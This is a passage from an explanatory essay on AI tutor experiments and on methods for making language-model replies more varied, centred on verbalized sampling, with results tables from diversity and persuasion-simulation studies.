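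Personal explanations did not raise scores more than the stored one did, and explanations in general did not reliably beat showing only the correct equation. Participants still rated explanations as more effective, so asking learners how helpful an explanation was would have given the wrong result here, as it did in Turkey.

The tutor in this experiment also started the conversation after each attempt. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy website, which was set to coach students without giving answers but mostly waited for them to ask. In a two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, access to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, and Oreopoulos and Low note that practice on the site without AI produces similar gains. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median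 student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

A second experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), built the AI tutor into exercises that students had to master before moving on. This produced the most encouraging results on a delayed test, but they were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) gave 148 university students a tutor for mathematical proofs. Students who got it earlier did better on homework but not on exams.

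A tutor's policy can also control which problem comes next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with high-school students learning Python in Taipei. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, Bastani explains that the two groups differed only in the order of their practice problems. One group worked through the problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other, the program used students' chats and attempted solutions to decide when they were ready for something harder. This second group did better on the final exam.

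## Verbalized sampling as a way to get novel replies

A good hint can be the same for every student, but whether a new idea can be depends on what "new" means. Suppose the learner who failed the driving test asks for a new way to practise. A reply can be novel in three ways:

- It is new to the user. Advice to describe every hazard aloud while driving is new to a learner who has never heard it, even if the model gives it to everyone.
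- It is unlike the model's other replies to the same message. This matters when one user asks again or when thousands of users ask the same thing.
- It is unlike other models' replies. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), a test of 105 models, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in eight runs out of eight. Most models preferred another answer, so the reply was unusual for a language model, but Fable's own replies had no variety at all.

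Most experiments measure how much replies differ from one another, which a program can estimate, but whether a reply is new to the user depends on what the user already knows.

### How much models repeat themselves

NoveltyBench tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers in ten attempts, the most of any OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Small models often varied more, and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, it suggested Silver Mist (or Silvermist) three times and Luna Mist once. The researchers' own suggestions included Oolong, Jumpy and Greg.

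In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them by cosine similarity. For the 25 models in their main results, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

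A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Replies to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that replies to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so those replies were still somewhat repetitive, but less than the raw scores suggest.

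Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these requests would be. People might also favour comparing time to a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Newer models show little improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between replies from the same model. Four fifths of the replies compared time to a river.

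*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses problems whose solutions a program can check and count, which avoids the difficulty of judging similarity. GPT-5.6 Sol tried 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 solutions were correct, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Different models repeated different solutions, so mixing replies from two models covered more solutions than either model did alone. Adding a second model may help less with metaphors, because the models produce the same one most often.

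### Why preference tuning narrows the replies

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it on human preferences. Raters score or compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning raises the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows the replies because raters favour familiar text. They write the reward for a reply y to a message x as

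r(x,y) = q(x,y) + α · log p(y|x)

Here q is the reply's true quality, p is its probability under the original model, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text. If β is the strength of the penalty, a standard result gives the best tuned model, and substituting the reward into it takes one more line:

p_tuned(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

p_tuned(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^γ · exp(q(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

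When several replies are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The tuned model then samples each reply in proportion to its original probability raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose three jokes are equally good and α equals β, so that γ is 2. In the table, each squared probability is divided by the total of the squares, 0.38.

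| Joke | Original probability | Squared | Rescaled | Rescaled with a power of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The model comes to favour joke A even though no rater thought it was funnier.

To test whether raters have this preference, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to judge a reply more helpful if it was more probable under an untuned model. When the difference in probability between a reply and its alternative went from one standard deviation below average to one above, the reply's chance of being judged more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. However, predictable text may also be clearer, so raters may have preferred some replies for their clarity even though both replies in each pair were equally correct.

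Preference tuning also causes only part of the loss of diversity. The researchers tested published versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training and measured the diversity of its poems as 1 minus their average similarity. Diversity was 45.4% in the original model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example replies, and 10.8% after preference tuning. The model therefore lost about 25 of the 35 points before preference tuning began.

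### Asking for several replies with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt and the choice of reply:

1. The prompt asks for, say, five possible replies, each with a probability.
2. The model writes the replies and the numbers.
3. A program draws one reply, usually in proportion to the stated probabilities.

For the learner driver, the model might list extra lessons (0.45), a mock test (0.25), driving the test route at a quiet time (0.15), describing hazards aloud (0.10) and watching a friend's lesson from the back seat (0.05). A direct request might produce extra lessons nearly every time, but a random draw using these probabilities would pick them less than half the time. To get less common ideas, the prompt can require each probability to be below a threshold such as 0.10. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds produced more diverse outputs.

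The tuned model still gives a typical response, but when the prompt requests five jokes, that response is a list of five different jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that the stated probabilities can reproduce the original model's distribution if they are accurate. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

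This also limits the method, because reproducing what people commonly write gives variety but not originality. When asked directly for a joke about cars, a model answered all five times that the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. Verbalized sampling produced five different jokes, including one about a Jedi who drives a "Toy-Yoda" and one about a sheep with a "Lamb-orghini". These were new compared with the model's other replies, but probably familiar to people who like puns.

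### Variety and quality in creative writing

The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes. For each prompt, the researchers collected 30 replies per method and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score their quality. The table gives results for poems, averaged across all nine models. "List" means asking for five poems without probabilities.

| Model | Diversity: direct / list / verbalized | Quality: direct / list / verbalized |
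|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 / 10.6 / 15.2 | 68.6 / 65.6 / 63.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 / 17.2 / 17.0 | 60.6 / 61.4 / 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 / 22.2 / 28.2 | 65.6 / 66.4 / 65.0 |
| o3 | 13.2 / 26.8 / 26.0 | 77.0 / 76.9 / 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 / 24.2 / 28.0 | 48.7 / 41.5 / 41.5 |
| Average of nine models | 11.4 / 18.3 / 21.9 | 61.9 / 61.2 / 61.0 |

Diversity nearly doubled, while quality, averaged across the models, fell by less than a point. Quality fell by five points for GPT-4.1 and seven for Llama, but rose by nine for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was judging its own poems. Two more elaborate versions, one in which the model reasons before listing and one that asks for further batches in the same conversation, often avoided the loss. With the second, GPT-4.1 scored 69.6 for quality and 16.2 for diversity.

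About two thirds of the average gain in diversity came from asking for a list, and the rest came from adding probabilities. The split depended on the task when people rated pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompts, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For stories, asking for a list barely raised the score (2.74 to 2.76), while verbalized sampling raised it to 3.06.

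For questions with many correct answers, asking for probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 89.3% and 92.4%, respectively.

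### Simulated donors in persuasion dialogues

The experiment most relevant to conversation used PersuasionForGood, the charity dialogues described earlier. The model being tested played the person asked to donate, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. Each simulated donor had the persona of a real participant, and the researchers compared the donations with those in 200 human conversations.

At every turn, the model wrote several possible answers and gave each a probability. In one version, the model decided how many answers to write, and a program picked one at random with equal chances. In the other, the model always wrote five, and the program picked one at random according to the stated probabilities.

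The researchers compared the distributions of real and simulated donations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of real people but 10% of simulated ones gave 10 cents or less, and no other amount showed a larger gap, the distance would be 0.30. They also measured how far each simulated donation was from the real participant's. The results for the prompting methods are averages over nine models.

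| Method | Distance between distributions | Average error per donation | Distinct-2 | Reading grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.390 | 0.649 | 0.633 | 5.1 |
| List without probabilities | 0.287 | 0.638 | 0.726 | 5.4 |
| Verbalized, equal chances | 0.198 | 0.625 | 0.763 | 5.2 |
| Verbalized, stated probabilities | 0.246 | 0.628 | 0.760 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the dialogues | 0.119 | 0.608 | 0.791 | 3.5 |
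| Human participants | – | – | 0.809 | 3.6 |

Verbalized sampling nearly halved the distance between the distributions of simulated and real donations but reduced the error per donation by only 4%. It made the simulated donors vary more like a real crowd, without making it much easier to predict what a particular person would give. In all nine models, drawing from the answers with equal chances gave a smaller distance than following the stated probabilities. Those probabilities may therefore have contributed little, although the two versions also differed in how many answers the model wrote. Fine-tuning a small model on the dialogues still worked better on average and came much closer to the participants' plain language.

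The conversations also became less uniformly agreeable. One simulated donor said money was tight, offered 10 cents, then decided to keep the full $2 for groceries. Another donor, simulated with a direct prompt, gave $1, and the two chatbots then spent several turns thanking each other.

More realistic simulated people would help train systems such as AFlow, which learns from conversations with a simulated help-seeker. But the persuader in this experiment did not use verbalized sampling, so the results don't show whether a chatbot with more varied arguments would persuade more people.

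### Temperature, requests for originality and retrieved facts

Raising the temperature is the traditional way to get variety. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. If a program could apply it to whole replies, the tuned model would become

p_new(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(γ/T) · exp(q(x,y)/(βT))

With γ = 2, a temperature of 2 would turn 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but it would also halve the exponent that favours good replies over bad ones. In practice, temperature acts on one word at a time, so a single unlikely word can send the rest of a reply off course.

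Zhang, Yu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verbalized sampling consistently balanced diversity and quality better, and adjusting the temperature as well improved the balance further. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p, which filters out relatively unlikely words, but 61.2% of pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8.

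Asking for originality is even simpler, but it tends to replace one favourite answer with another. *The One-Word Census* concludes that a request for something unusual retrieves "the mode of unusualness". In NoveltyBench, telling a model to act as a producer of unique answers barely helped. Asking for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the conversation worked much better, and brought three large models roughly level with a group of eight people.

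Schaeffer and colleagues got more mixed results for metaphors. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of how widely the replies' vectors were spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. Among replies that the labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

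Developers can also change the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six open models a word-association test, and each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. Adjusting the models' weights cut that share by 10.2 percentage points, and steering vectors also reduced repetition. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answer in response to special tokens, much as control codes make a model write in different styles.

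All these methods draw on what the model learned in training. Retrieval can add something from outside, such as a little-known fact from Wikipedia, and the program can record which facts it has already told each user. Retrieval is therefore better suited to finding something new to a particular person, though Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not compare it with these methods. An unfamiliar fact may still be unwelcome. Chirpy Cardinal's users showed interest in fewer than half of the linked topics it offered. Rare words also don't guarantee a sensible reply, and in the PersonaChat experiment, strong specificity control produced strings of odd words.

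### Whether more variety is more useful

A diversity score alone cannot show that replies have become more useful, but *Forty Shades of Blue* notes that most evaluations measure diversity or quality in isolation. NoveltyBench combines them in a utility score for k replies:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of reply i from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the reply differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The chance that the user asks for another reply, p, is set to 0.8. With three replies, the weights are about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. Variety can make up for lower quality, but only to a point. Giving the same reply of quality 8 three times scores 3.3, because only the first counts, while three different replies score 4.0 if each has quality 4 and 3.0 if each has quality 3.

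The benchmark's results show the same trade-off. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many different answers as GPT-4o but had lower utility (2.81 against 3.27). Gemma 2 2B gave 5.66 different answers and had the highest utility of all 20 models, at 4.63. However, the quality scores came from a reward model, and reward models may score familiar text higher, as the raters do.

The best evidence that verbalized sampling produces useful variety comes from mathematics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition questions with each prompting method. Another model solved them, and the researchers trained three smaller models on the solutions. The small models' average accuracy on standard tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on directly prompted questions, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. Accuracy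 improved even though some questions were flawed. One published example requires a line from corner A of a triangle to bisect the angle at corner C, which is impossible.

No comparable test exists for conversation. The human raters judged how different pairs of replies were, but did not say whether they had learned anything or would use an idea. A person who asks for one joke can't tell whether the model tells everyone the same one. Generating the other four candidates makes that person wait longer and uses more computation, and they benefit mainly if they ask again or if the reply drawn happens to suit them better.

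Many requests don't call for variety. Zhang and colleagues point out in NoveltyBench that a person asked repeatedly to name the best car would probably keep giving the same answer, and that medical and legal advice needs to be consistent. The learner driver may want five ways to practise, but should get the same answer every time they ask whether a serious fault fails the test.
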